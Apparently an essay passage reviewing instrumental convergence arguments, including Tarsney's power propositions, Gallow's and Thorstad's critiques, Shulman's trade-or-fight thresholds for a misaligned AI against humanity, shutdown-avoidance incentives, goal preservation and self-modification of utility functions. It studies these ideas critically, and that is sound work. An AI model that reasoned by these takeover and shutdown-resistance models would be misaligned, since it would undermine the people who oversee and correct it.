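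The proof of Proposition 1, on inclusion, begins like the proof about budgets. The best option in the smaller set is still available in the larger one, so the agent cannot do worse. The proof then adds that, for any lottery found only in the larger set, some utility function ranks it above everything in the smaller set, as do all sufficiently similar utility functions. Under the measure over goals, a random agent has some chance of having one of these functions.

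Suppose one door offers a choice between outcomes a and b, and another offers a choice between a, b and c. If ties have zero probability, c is best for a third of random agents, and those agents all take the second door. The rest are indifferent between the doors and choose at random, so two-thirds of all agents take the second door. An economist using only the proof about budgets could conclude only that nobody does worse by taking the second door.

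Proposition 2, on interiority, gives a stronger result. Suppose an agent with no influence faces three equally likely outcomes, while an agent with a little influence can raise the probability of any one of them to 40 per cent, leaving 30 per cent for each of the others. An agent with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for the outcomes has an expected utility of 0.5 without influence and 0.55 with it. Every agent that is not indifferent between all three outcomes gains from influence and so chooses to have it.

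Economists reach a similar conclusion about money by assuming that consumers are never satiated. Tarsney does not need this assumption, because as long as every outcome has some probability, an agent with any preferences can gain by shifting a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Ines, who wants to hear one concert, has no use for more than £20 if the concert is certain to take place, but she does if it might be cancelled and more money would make that less likely.

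Tarsney also shows that such an agent will take some risk to gain power. Suppose that trying to reach the position with influence has a probability p of leading to the worst outcome instead. The agent with utilities 1, 0.5 and 0 accepts the risk if (1 − p) × 0.55 is greater than 0.5, that is, if p is below about 9 per cent. The proposition guarantees that this limit is above zero for every random agent, but the limit may be small.

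Survival is one of Tarsney's applications. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so only one lottery is open to it. A surviving agent could presumably bring about the same lottery by doing nothing, and it could do other things too. The same reasoning applies to free information, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. The case for all-purpose resources is weaker, and Tarsney admits that it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to suppose that they help with every goal.

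How survival is modeled affects whether the AI thesis is new. Turner and colleagues had to shuffle goals to compare shutdown with staying on, because the outcomes open to a running agent did not include being off. Tarsney supposes that a running agent can get the same result as shutdown by staying idle. If so, the old proof about budgets already covers survival. Which description is right depends on whether the agent cares only about what happens in the world or also about whether it is switched on.

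The other two relations in the table correspond to Turner's use of copies. Proposition 3 shows that permuted inclusion guarantees little. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first is the upper lottery with the probabilities of outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, and the second is an extra option. Yet agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 go up and those with the opposite preference go down, so random agents divide evenly. The extra lottery helps only agents that would have gone down without it. Under permuted interiority, Proposition 4 guarantees that more than half of agents choose the more powerful position, but some will still prefer what only the other position offers.

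Some philosophers find such results too easy to be interesting. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that if "power" means an ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then power is trivially useful, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney replies that elementary results can still be informative. I. J. Good's theorem that free information never hurts is useful even though information is almost never free, and economists learn from models of infinitely repeated games that nobody will play. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but Tarsney accepts a more serious limitation. Real options rarely stand in any of these relations, because most actions open some possibilities and close others.

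### Why no measure of power ranks every choice

A numerical measure of each position's power would allow every pair of positions to be ranked. Tarsney suggests using the highest probability an agent could give to an event, averaged over all possible events. Proposition 5 shows that neither the ranking this measure produces nor any other complete ranking is convergent for all random goals.

The proof compares two kinds of influence. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent with a veto can rule out one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. An agent with a boost can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the others.

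An agent that is easy to please assigns a utility of 0 to one outcome and 1 to the other nine. It chooses the veto, which removes the bad outcome and gives an expected utility of 1, over the boost, which gives 11/12, or about 0.92. An agent that is hard to please assigns 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other nine. It chooses the boost, which gives an expected utility of 3/12, or 0.25, over the veto, which gives 1/9, or about 0.11.

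Suppose 99 per cent of agents are easy to please, with each outcome equally likely to be the one a given agent dislikes, and the other 1 per cent have utilities spread over all the remaining possibilities. This distribution meets Tarsney's three conditions, and at least 99 per cent of agents choose the veto. If 99 per cent are hard to please instead, the conditions still hold but at least 99 per cent choose the boost, so no ranking of the two positions can be right for both populations.

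This result also applies to a measure based on averages. If the ten utilities are independent and equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the average value is 0.545 for the veto and 0.568 for the boost. An observer who used these averages to predict a population that was easy to please would be wrong about almost everyone.

A similar limit applies to budgets in economics. If Vera and Max each have £100, and concerts cost £20 and fishing trips £10, Vera could buy five concerts and Max could buy ten trips. If the prices were swapped, Vera could buy ten concerts and Max only five trips. Neither set of prices is better for consumers in general, and an economist would have to know how many consumers share Vera's tastes and how many share Max's to say which is better for most of them. An observer would likewise need to know about the goals of Tarsney's agents, but would need to know less when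 the agents have a good chance of almost complete control.

### Gallow's weaker biases

Gallow also gives a superintelligent agent, called Sia, random desires, but finds less convergence than Tarsney does. The desires are for "worlds", or complete ways things could turn out. The strength of Sia's desire for each world has the same expected value, is equally likely to be a given amount above or below it, and is independent of the strength of its other desires. Gallow also assumes that the description of a world includes what Sia did to bring it about. Two actions therefore never lead to the same world, so Tarsney's relation of inclusion, in which one action offers everything that another does and more, cannot hold between them.

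In any single decision between two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. For every set of desires that favours the first action, an equally likely set favours the second. In this second set, Sia likes less than average, by the same amount, everything it liked more than average in the first. If Sia can stay safe or play one round of Russian roulette, half of all random desires favour playing. Surviving after pulling the trigger and surviving without pulling it are different worlds, and Sia may care a great deal about the difference.

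With three or more actions, if the desires follow the same normal distribution, Sia is more likely to choose an action that leaves less to chance. The expected utility of an uncertain action is an average over several worlds, some of which Sia likes more than others, so it tends to be middling. An action with a certain result is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, the chances of choosing the three actions are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. Even without the normal distribution, Sia has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing each of n actions, which is 25 per cent for three actions and 12.5 per cent for four.

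Gallow finds two more biases when decisions come in sequence. Sia tends to keep its present desires and to choose actions that lead to more choices later. For example, suppose Sia is offered ten prizes, one a day, and can take that day's prize or wait for the next. If its desires for the prizes all follow the same distribution, there is a 10 per cent chance that it likes the first prize best, and so a 90 per cent chance that it waits.

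The second of these is the closest thing to power-seeking that Gallow finds, but it is not a bias towards survival. In a longer game of Russian roulette, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or pull the trigger and face the same choice again if it survives. Pulling the trigger can lead to more choices, so random desires tend to favour it. The bias also does not clearly favour getting rid of people, because Sia might have more decisions to make with them around than alone. Gallow adds that one choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

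In the comments on a draft that Gallow posted online, a reader objected that none of the models included anything like acquiring resources or technology. The reader suggested a model with a million time steps and a world described by a thousand numbers, in which agents could gather resources early and use them for greater control later. The reader thought most random agents would surely do so. Gallow answered that the model would have two opposing biases. More plans begin by gathering resources, but those plans also leave more to chance, and Gallow did not know which effect would be stronger. Gallow's results therefore do not rule out a strong bias towards resources in a world like ours.

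Another reader questioned the assumption that desires for different worlds are independent, since worlds can share features. This objection is stronger because almost any recognisable goal violates the assumption. A machine that wants paperclips values two worlds equally if they contain the same number of paperclips. Suppose that Sia cares only about how things end up, that surviving would let it choose among nine outcomes, and that death is a tenth outcome. It then plays a single round of Russian roulette only if it prefers death to all nine, which is true for 10 per cent of random goals instead of 50. The figure falls only because the assumption about which worlds count as different has changed.

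### Thorstad's Dreamland

Thorstad uses the same kind of assumption against the argument about shutdown. Suppose again that an agent can reach ten end states, one of which is shutdown, so that shutdown is best for 10 per cent of random goals. Now suppose that shutdown is replaced with Dreamland, a region the agent can never leave. Dreamland contains 81 harmless states, in each of which the agent counts sheep in a slightly different way. The agent can move freely among them and stay in whichever it likes best. Dreamland now accounts for 81 of the 90 possible end states, or 90 per cent. The reasoning that implied most agents would avoid shutdown now implies that most will enter Dreamland and count sheep for ever.

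Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two bad options. If they accept the result, developers could easily remedy the danger by teaching their systems about Dreamland. If they reply that an intelligent agent would see that the 81 states are much alike and value them similarly, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will choose, and little follows from shutdown being a single state.

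The second reply is surely right about the sheep. If every agent valued Dreamland's 81 states equally, Dreamland would be best for only 10 per cent of random goals, as shutdown was. If half of agents cared about the differences and half did not, the figure would be 50 per cent. Turner's defenders could add that the nine states outside Dreamland differ in ways relevant to many goals, such as how much matter the agent has rearranged, while the states inside differ only in what the agent is doing to itself. That is plausible for agents with goals about the outside world, but the theorems do not establish which goals agents will have.

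Economists met this problem in random utility models and illustrate it with an example about buses. Suppose half of commuters prefer the car and half prefer a red bus. The bus company then paints some of its buses blue. If a researcher treats the blue bus as a third option with its own independent utility, and all three options are equally likely to be best, the model implies that two-thirds of commuters will now take a bus. In reality, hardly anyone cares about the colour, and half of commuters still drive. Economists responded with models in which similar options have related utilities, and they estimate the strength of that relationship from data on people's choices. The 81 options in Dreamland are similar in the same way as the red and blue buses.

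### Shuffled goals and actual agents

Thorstad's other objection is that we can learn little about a given agent by shuffling its goals, because it acts on the goals it has. Suppose someone could help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the values to the outcomes, and helping is best in only six of them. The person's helpfulness still isn't luck, because nobody's character is drawn at random from 24 possibilities. With another 96 crimes on the list, helping would be best in only 1 per cent of shuffles, but the person would be no more tempted to commit any of the crimes.

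Krakovna and Kramar provide a partial answer, because every swapped goal they count fits the agent's training equally well. The agent's past behaviour alone therefore gives no reason to favour one of these goals over another. People, however, extend what they have learned to new cases. A child who has learned not to steal sweets also knows not to steal a bicycle. Thorstad expects capable AI systems to generalise similarly. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, refused and gave the right moral reasons. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do, but it suggests that the swapped goals are not all equally likely.

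An agent might also like or dislike power for its own sake, just as the monk who wished to own nothing disliked wealth. Tarsney suggests that an observer who knows nothing about an agent's preferences should consider a dislike of power no more likely than a liking for it. The two possibilities would then roughly cancel out, and random agents might still tend to seek power. But developers who train their systems not to seek power have some reason to expect a dislike of it, and the better the training works, the more reason they have.

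Tarsney adds that exact probabilities may not matter much, since even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. That is sound advice about caution, but Dreamland shows that an observer who divides the possible outcomes differently may arrive at 10 per cent or 90 per cent, so the argument still depends on a choice of measure.

### What would justify a measure

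Putting a measure over goals supports two kinds of conclusion that the proof about budgets does not. It can show that more than half of agents will choose an option, rather than only that no agent does worse with it, and it can compare options when neither includes everything the other offers. Economists could already draw both kinds of conclusion about commuters, using tastes they had estimated. In the AI version, researchers try to draw them about agents whose goals nobody has observed, using a measure meant to represent ignorance of those goals.

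Tarsney's approach is the most cautious, because Propositions 1 to 4 hold for a whole family of distributions rather than a single one. But it still requires deciding which outcomes count as different before swapping utilities between them. Turner and colleagues make a further choice by giving equal weight to every permutation of a reward function.

A measure would be better based on information about how an agent came to have its goals. The settings in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem are useful here because developers do vary the rewards and other settings they use in training. Researchers could train many systems with such variations, put them in new situations, and record what share kept their options open. Those shares would be based on observation, but they would apply only to systems and situations similar enough to the ones tested.

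McFadden's work shows how useful such a measure can be. Before BART, the Bay Area's rail system, opened in the 1970s, his team estimated commuters' tastes from the journeys they were already making by car and bus. The team forecast that 6.3 per cent of them would take the train, and 6.2 per cent did. The official forecast had been 15 per cent.

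## Does a very strong optimizer behave differently from a consumer, a firm or an animal?

McFadden's commuters could only choose between a car and a train, while Bostrom and Omohundro are concerned with agents that could take control of the railway. A strong optimizer is an agent so capable that rivals, law and cost hardly limit what it can do. Many people who think the AI thesis goes beyond economics and biology have such an agent in mind, and they expect it to keep acquiring resources long after a consumer, a firm or an animal would have stopped. Whether they are right depends on what makes consumers, firms and animals stop.

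### What makes familiar agents stop

Economists and biologists recognise several limits on acquisition, and greater strength affects them differently.

| Limit | Example | Does greater strength remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Satiation | Ines wants to hear one concert and has no use for a second | No, because it depends on what she wants |
| Diminishing returns | Each extra computer helps the chess robot less than the one before | Partly, if the agent can invent new uses |
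| Cost | The robot stops when another computer costs more than it is worth | Largely, if better technology makes acquisition cheap |
| Rivals | A predator that hunts more widely meets other predators | Yes, unless the rivals grow stronger too |
| Law | A thief expects the police to catch him | Yes, if nobody can enforce it |

An agent with diminishing returns stops acquiring a resource only when the time and effort of getting more outweigh the benefit. The chess robot stopped at 125 computers because the time and effort of getting each further one lowered its utility by 0.1. If c is that loss, the robot stops at 1.25/c² computers. Halving the loss to 0.05 raises the number to 500, and cutting the loss to 0.01 raises it to 12,500. As c approaches zero, the number rises without limit, although each computer is still worth less to the robot than the one before. A second concert, by contrast,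 is worth nothing to Ines, so she will not pay even a penny for it, however rich or powerful she becomes.

An agent's goals can also limit the resources it acquires by giving it reasons against some ways of getting them. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank does not depend on the police or the risk of failure, so making him more powerful would not change his mind.

Among familiar agents, firms come closest to having no internal limit on what they acquire. If a company's utility is its profit, as Omohundro suggests, it never reaches satiation, and only costs, competitors and governments limit it. The East India Company, a trading firm with its own army, operated far from the British courts and often against divided opponents. From the 1750s it took over the government of much of India. The profit motive is enough to explain this, since the company had found that collecting taxes could be more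 profitable than buying cloth.

### Absolute power

Tarsney gives the most general argument that an optimizer's strength matters. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. No expected-utility maximiser can do better than this, because it can always choose the outcome it likes best. Lesser forms of power may not appeal to every agent. In Tarsney's work, agents that were easy to please preferred a veto over one outcome in ten, while those that were hard to please preferred an increase in the probability of one outcome.

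Absolute power is more tempting to a hard-to-please agent than to an easy-to-please one. An easy-to-please agent with a veto can already rule out the one outcome it dislikes, so it would take no risk to gain absolute power. With a boost instead, its expected utility is 11/12, and it would accept a risk of up to about 8 per cent of ending up with that outcome. A hard-to-please agent with a boost has an expected utility of only 0.25 and would accept a risk of up to 75 per cent.

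Nobody is likely to have absolute power in the strict sense, and such power may be impossible if we describe outcomes in enough detail. Tarsney replies that near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because expected utility changes smoothly with the probabilities. If the hard-to-please agent could bring about any outcome with 99 per cent probability, it would still accept a risk of nearly 75 per cent to gain that power.

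Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than about agents who are among many with similar power. Today, even the most powerful people cannot get close to controlling everything, and trying is dangerous and means giving up things they may want, such as a quiet private life.

The reasoning behind this is old. An agent with absolute power has the largest possible menu, and Kreps's first condition already implies that no menu is better than the one that contains everything. Economists have rarely needed this extreme case because no consumer's budget comes close to it. Tarsney shows how a thesis that is uninformative about most choices becomes informative as an agent approaches absolute power.

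One agent can also have absolute power without taking power from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. If the friends want different toppings and will not give way, one of them can be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others cannot prevent it. Predicting what a strong agent would do to weaker ones therefore requires a theory of what happens when their wishes conflict.

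### Economies in which the strong take from the weak

Jack Hirshleifer, an economist who studied conflict, complained in 1994 that the main tradition in his subject had almost entirely overlooked "crime, war, and politics". He wrote that grabbing what you want and defending what you have are "economic activity too". Piccione and Rubinstein quote this complaint in *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007) and list several exceptions. Stergios Skaperdas analysed how people divide their effort between production and coercion without property rights. Herschel Grossman built a similar model of production and illegal appropriation, and Boaz Moselle and Ben Polak compared anarchy with rule by a predatory state.

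Economists often describe a fight as a contest in which each side's chance of winning is its share of the total fighting effort, a model that Gordon Tullock made popular in 1980. If two sides put in efforts of x and y,

chance that the first side wins = x/(x + y)

When two equally strong rivals fight over a prize worth £100, each does best to spend £25, given what the other spends. Each wins half the time and gains £25 on average, and the fight uses up half the value of the prize. If one side can produce fighting effort at a ninth of the other's cost, both do best to spend £9. The stronger side then wins 90 per cent of the time and gains £81 on average, while the weaker side gains £1. As the stronger side's cost falls towards zero, with nothing else in the model changed, it comes ever closer to winning the whole prize for nothing.

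Piccione and Rubinstein start from that extreme. In their "jungle", everyone knows who is stronger than whom, and a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has without using up any resources. The jungle is in equilibrium when no agent wants anything that it could take from someone weaker or from the goods that nobody holds. Such an equilibrium results when the strongest agent chooses its favourite bundle from all the goods, the second strongest chooses from what remains, and so on down the ranking.

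Weaker agents get a share of resources because each stronger agent can consume only a limited amount. If there are 100 units of food and three agents, from strongest to weakest, can eat 30, 50 and 40 units, they end up with 30, 50 and 20. The strongest agent gets less than the second because it can eat less. It would still take only 30 units if it were a million times stronger than the second, but if it could use all 100, the others would get none.

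Piccione and Rubinstein use the jungle partly to question the rhetoric of standard economic theory. Under their main assumptions, its equilibrium is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Economists often cite efficiency as a merit of markets, but the jungle's efficient equilibrium can leave the weakest agent hungry. Trade and force can also produce the same result. In one example, a chief owns all the houses and wants only gold, while several merchants own different amounts of gold and each wants one house. In a market, the richest merchant gets his favourite house, the next richest gets his favourite of those left, and so on. If the merchants instead take the houses by force, and richer merchants are also stronger, each gets the same house as in the market.

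The model leaves out much that would restrain real agents. Agents lose nothing by using force, and in the basic version the weak cannot form alliances against the strong. Piccione and Rubinstein also defend their assumption that appetites are limited, which some readers might reject. Without it, they write, the strongest agent gets everything and the model becomes uninteresting. They think there are physical limits on consumption, but they do not think that people's desire for wealth is limited. People want great wealth for status, display or influence, which the model leaves out.

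Bostrom worries about the case that Piccione and Rubinstein set aside as uninteresting. A machine whose goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible can always use more resources. If it can take them at no loss to itself, Piccione and Rubinstein's method of finding an equilibrium leaves nothing for anyone else. Economists can therefore describe this outcome without the theory of AI, but they had little reason to study it because no person or firm has both unlimited wants and the power to take everything without loss.

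A strong agent may also spare people because they are useful to it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that a bandit who settles in one place will take only part of what the villagers produce, since they will not plant crops he is going to steal. Suppose they produce 100 × (1 − t) units of crops a year when he takes a share t. He does best to take half, which brings him 25 units a year, because they would produce nothing if he took everything. This restraint depends on his having no better use for the land. If he had machines that could grow 60 units a year there without any villagers, he would do better to drive them out.

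### When an AI would trade and when it would fight

In an analysis devoted to Omohundro's drives, Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, asks when an AI with no concern for people would start a conflict with them. The answer depends on how its expected utility from cooperating compares with what it expects from successful and failed aggression. If C is the utility of cooperating, S the utility of winning a fight, F the utility of losing one and p the chance of winning, it fights when

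p × S + (1 − p) × F > C

Suppose an AI can hold 10 per cent of the world's resources by trading peacefully. If it fights and wins, it will hold 80 per cent, because the war destroys some resources and others remain out of reach. If it loses, it will have nothing. When its utility is proportional to its share, it fights if its chance of winning is more than 12.5 per cent (0.1/0.8). When its utility is the square root of its share, each further gain matters less, and it needs a chance of more than about 35.4 per cent. If it is satiated at 10 per cent, it gains nothing by fighting, even when victory is certain.

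The AI's peaceful share also affects how good its chances have to be:

| Share from trading | Fights above this chance, if utility is proportional to share | Fights above this chance, if utility is the square root of share | If satiated at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% | 35.4% | never |
| 20% | 25% | 50% | never |
| 40% | 50% | 70.7% | never |

Shulman concludes that the drives are less threatening in an AI that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of doing so. Reducing the AI's chance of success also gives it less reason to attack. In the example, an AI with proportional utility and a 20 per cent chance of winning will fight. If people can cut that chance to 10 per cent, the danger falls by more than half, because the AI then prefers to trade.

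Shulman also suggests two ways to reduce the risk if nobody can make a reliably safe AI. Developers could build systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy, as in the last column of the table, and people could credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it could get by force. Sharing more helps a great deal against an AI of moderate strength. An AI with a 50 per cent chance of winning a war will keep the peace in return for 40 per cent of resources if its utility is proportional to resources, or 20 per cent if its utility is their square root. If its chance of winning is 95 per cent, those figures rise to 76 and 72 per cent, and people would have to give up nearly as much as they would lose in a war.

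Promises are also hard to keep while one side is growing stronger. An AI that accepts 20 per cent this year may be able to demand 70 per cent later, and if people foresee this, they may try to disable it now. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave the same problem as a reason why states sometimes fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would. If an AI with proportional utility thinks there is an even chance that people will break their promise and leave it with nothing, it will value a promised 10 per cent at only 5 per cent, and will fight if its chance of winning is above 6.25 per cent.

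*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) derives a similar threshold for an AI that people might shut down. The threshold depends partly on how patient the AI is and how likely people are to shut it down. In a simple case of this kind, an AI receives a reward of 1 at each step while it is running and has a 1 per cent chance of being permanently shut down after each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its expected total is about 50, and removing the threat would raise this to 100. It would therefore give up almost 50 to be safe from shutdown. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are 9.2 and 10, so it would give up only 0.8.

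In all these models, a small change in an agent's strength can change its behaviour abruptly. The AI with proportional utility trades when its chance of winning is 12 per cent and fights when it is 13 per cent, though its goal and reasoning are the same. Bostrom similarly warns that a machine that calculates digits of pi might cooperate for as long as cooperation gave it the most digits, then turn on people once it expected more from destroying them. Years of peaceful trade with a weak agent are therefore poor evidence of what it would do if it became strong. Much of the evidence about human beings is limited in the same way, because very few people have ever been able to take most of the world's resources.

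### From some power to catastrophic power

The AI with proportional utility seeks the largest share it can get, and no other consideration counts against fighting. Thorstad thinks that people who warn of an AI catastrophe should defend assumptions like these. Their argument depends on what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

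A common argument for the stronger claim is that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning that they will have goals people don't want them to have. Thorstad points out that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that values people drinking green tea slightly too much is misaligned, but if it otherwise shares human values, it has a great deal to lose from a catastrophe. According to Thorstad, misalignment would be severe enough to support the stronger claim if an agent gave far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or if it cared about other goals so much that an achievable amount of success would outweigh that harm.

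In the trade-or-fight example, suppose the AI loses h units of utility if it harms people by fighting. With proportional utility and a 95 per cent chance of winning, it fights only if 0.8 × 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.66 is greater than h. An AI with an h of 0.8 therefore does not fight, but one with an h of 0.1 does, which is Thorstad's first kind of misalignment. The second kind, which is easier to overlook, appears when the stakes are higher. If victory would also open up resources in space worth a hundred times as much, the expected gain from fighting rises to about 76, and even an AI with an h of 0.8 fights. A concern for people that restrains a weak agent may therefore not restrain a strong one, unless that concern grows with the stakes or rules out some actions altogether.

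Thorstad doubts that training will produce such extreme goals. AI systems have often learned the wrong thing. One agent, which lost reward for every unwatered tomato it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another, which was rewarded for opening chests, learned to collect keys for their own sake. But these were simple systems, and Thorstad expects more capable ones, trained on a much wider range of situations, to make fewer and smaller mistakes. Thorstad may be right about mistakes that come from misunderstanding. The argument is less reassuring about a system that understands what people want but has come to want something else, which the orthogonality thesis allows.

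Thorstad makes a similar point about shutdown in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, since staying on may help with one of an agent's goals and harm the rest. Suppose a research assistant values finishing its project at 10 and following its operators' instructions at 5, and the operators try to switch it off near the end. Resisting would raise its chance of finishing from 90 to 100 per cent, which is worth 1, but it would lose the 5 for following instructions, so it does better to let them switch it off. Thorstad notes that an existential catastrophe would greatly hinder many final goals, so anyone who expects agents to risk one has to say what else those agents want and how much weight they give it.

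This is compatible with Tarsney's result about absolute power, which applies to agents with any number of goals as long as a single utility function combines them. An agent might welcome absolute power if someone handed it over and still refuse every available way of taking it. Thorstad, for example, would not rob a bank but would presumably accept the same sum as a gift.

### More than what?

Sharadin argues that Bostrom's conclusion depends on an ambiguity in the idea that acquiring resources "promotes" a goal. On a natural reading, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than it would have been otherwise, but philosophers have found it hard to say what "otherwise" means.

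One suggestion is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than doing nothing would. Sharadin's counterexample is a job applicant who will get the job as long as he does not contact anyone. Doing nothing plainly promotes his goal, but on this account it cannot, because it cannot make success more likely than it already does. Another suggestion is to compare the action with what the agent would otherwise do. Suppose that writing to either the department chair or the dean would guarantee the applicant the job, and that he would write to the dean if he didn't write to the chair. On this account, writing to the chair does not promote his goal, even though it guarantees success.

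Sharadin's solution is to say that an action promotes a goal only in contrast with some other action. Writing to the chair rather than to the hostile college president promotes the applicant's goal, while writing to the chair rather than the dean does not. Claims about resources then need a contrast too, and Sharadin considers two:

- Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal. This is plausible but not alarming, since an agent will rarely have to choose between everything and nothing.
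- Acquiring extreme resources rather than moderate ones promotes almost any goal. This would be alarming, but Sharadin thinks it is false. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is just as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

A harmless claim about what someone has reason to do can sound sinister if it leaves out the alternative. A man called Brett will do better to eat people than to eat poison, almost whatever he wants. Saying only that Brett has a reason to eat people would be misleading, because his neighbours need to worry only if he is likely to face that choice. Sharadin adds that guaranteeing AI systems a basic income could keep them from having to choose between extreme resources and none.

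Sharadin's argument works well against the careless claim that more resources help with every goal, but less well against the claim about strong optimizers. Bostrom's agent with a goal of 32 paperclips could always use more resources to recheck its count. If having extreme rather than moderate resources raised its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, acquiring them would promote its goal on Sharadin's own account. Sharadin suspects that such reasons for acquiring resources are usually very weak, which seems right, and for an ordinary agent any real drawback would outweigh them. But drawbacks, by definition, hardly matter to a strong optimizer, so even a very weak reason might be enough for it to acquire the extra resources.

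A basic income would also work for only some goals. It has the same effect as a larger peaceful share in the trade-or-fight example. An AI satiated at 10 per cent would be content with it, but an AI with proportional utility that received 20 per cent would still fight if its chance of victory were above 25 per cent.

### Reasons to expect acquisition on a large scale

Bostrom thinks a machine with no interest in status or influence could still have reason to acquire more than the computing power it needs to run itself, even if people want great wealth mainly for status and influence. He thinks an agent with mature technology could turn basic resources such as matter and energy into almost anything it valued. It could also use them to think faster, keep backup copies of itself or build defences. Even an agent that cared only about one small region of space could use resources from elsewhere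 to work out how best to arrange that region and to protect it.

Bostrom also expects the cost of expansion to fall sharply. A von Neumann probe is a hypothetical spacecraft that travels to another star and builds copies of itself from the material it finds there. One successful probe could in principle settle a large part of the universe, and its launcher would bear only the cost of that first probe. As with the chess robot, a steep enough fall in cost leads an agent to acquire an enormous amount even when each further gain is small.

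Impatience might seem to set a limit, since gains in the distant future count for little today. Bostrom replies that distant costs count for equally little. Suppose that a probe costs 1 unit to launch and brings in 2 units ten years later. Discounted to the present, a launch t years from now is worth

γᵗ × (2γ¹⁰ − 1)

The sign of this expression does not depend on t. With an annual discount factor of 0.95, the part in brackets is about 0.2, so launching is worthwhile this year and in a million years. With a factor of 0.9, it is about −0.3, so launching is never worthwhile. An impatient agent may therefore never start expanding, but impatience does not make it stop once it has started.

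Bostrom attaches economic conditions to these economic arguments. Expansion may not be worth the effort for an agent without efficient technology, and an agent that starts late may find that others have already taken everything within reach. An agent's reasons for expanding are much harder to analyse if it is unsure whether it has powerful rivals. The arguments about how much effort expansion takes are also stronger for empty planets than for resources that people own and would defend.

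The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a different kind of argument that relies less on such an extreme agent. He writes that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition", so an AI with problematic objectives will generally have an incentive to gain it, other things being equal. This is one part of a longer argument with six premises. The first three are that by 2070 it will be possible to build powerful AI agents, that there will be strong incentives to do so, and that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. The other three are that some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways, that this will grow into the disempowerment of all humanity, and that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith at first put the probability of all six at about 5 per cent, and in 2022 raised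 it to more than 10 per cent.

The fourth premise is weaker than Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit because it is about some misaligned systems, not a wide range of intelligent agents. If each of 100 systems independently had a 1 per cent chance of seeking power on a large scale, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them did. Systems that share a design or training data would not be independent, so the chance might be much lower, but if one of them did seek power, many others might do the same.

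That power-seeking by some systems would grow into the disempowerment of everyone is a separate premise, and rivals matter most to this premise. A single system among a hundred equals would face 99 others that could stop it. Tarsney thinks convergence predicts little about any one agent in such a world, and the contest between equals there wastes half the prize. But such rivals protect people only if some of them have a reason to. In Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle, what remains for the weakest depends on how much all the stronger agents together can consume, even if none is much stronger than the next.

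## Do the drives to preserve goals and to self-improve have older counterparts?

The agents in Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle can take each other's goods, but they cannot change their own preferences or make themselves stronger. Omohundro and Bostrom expect advanced AI systems to be able to do both, and predict that such systems would refuse most changes to their final goals and seek most improvements to their abilities. The drives to acquire resources and to survive have clear precedents in economics and biology, so the theory of instrumental convergence may add most to earlier work in its treatment of goal preservation and self-improvement.

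### Judging a new goal by the old one

The argument for goal preservation starts with an agent whose goal extends into the future. Its later actions will affect whether that goal is achieved, and they will serve whatever goal it has at the time. A change of goal is therefore usually a loss by the standard of its present goal. Suppose Omohundro's chess robot expects to win 1,000 chess games, but would win only 500 if someone made it care about checkers too. It would refuse the change because it would win fewer chess games and does not yet care about winning at checkers.

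*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) makes the same point about a paperclip-maximising machine that is considering whether to adopt another goal. Its current goal still applies while it decides, so it compares the options by how many paperclips each will lead to.

Bostrom applies the argument for goal preservation only to final goals, since any sensible agent revises its instrumental goals as it learns. He thinks that for software, keeping the same goal is in a sense more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops if another copy with the same goal keeps running. Omohundro argues that each copy would still usually protect itself, because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

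*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalized the argument as theorems. In its example, a program plays chess by typing moves and is rewarded for winning. It discovers that typing a certain command would replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Whether it types the command depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose its discount factor is 0.9, and it now expects an average reward of 0.6 per step but would expect only 0.05 if it stopped choosing its moves to win.

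| Type of agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | by the utility function it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
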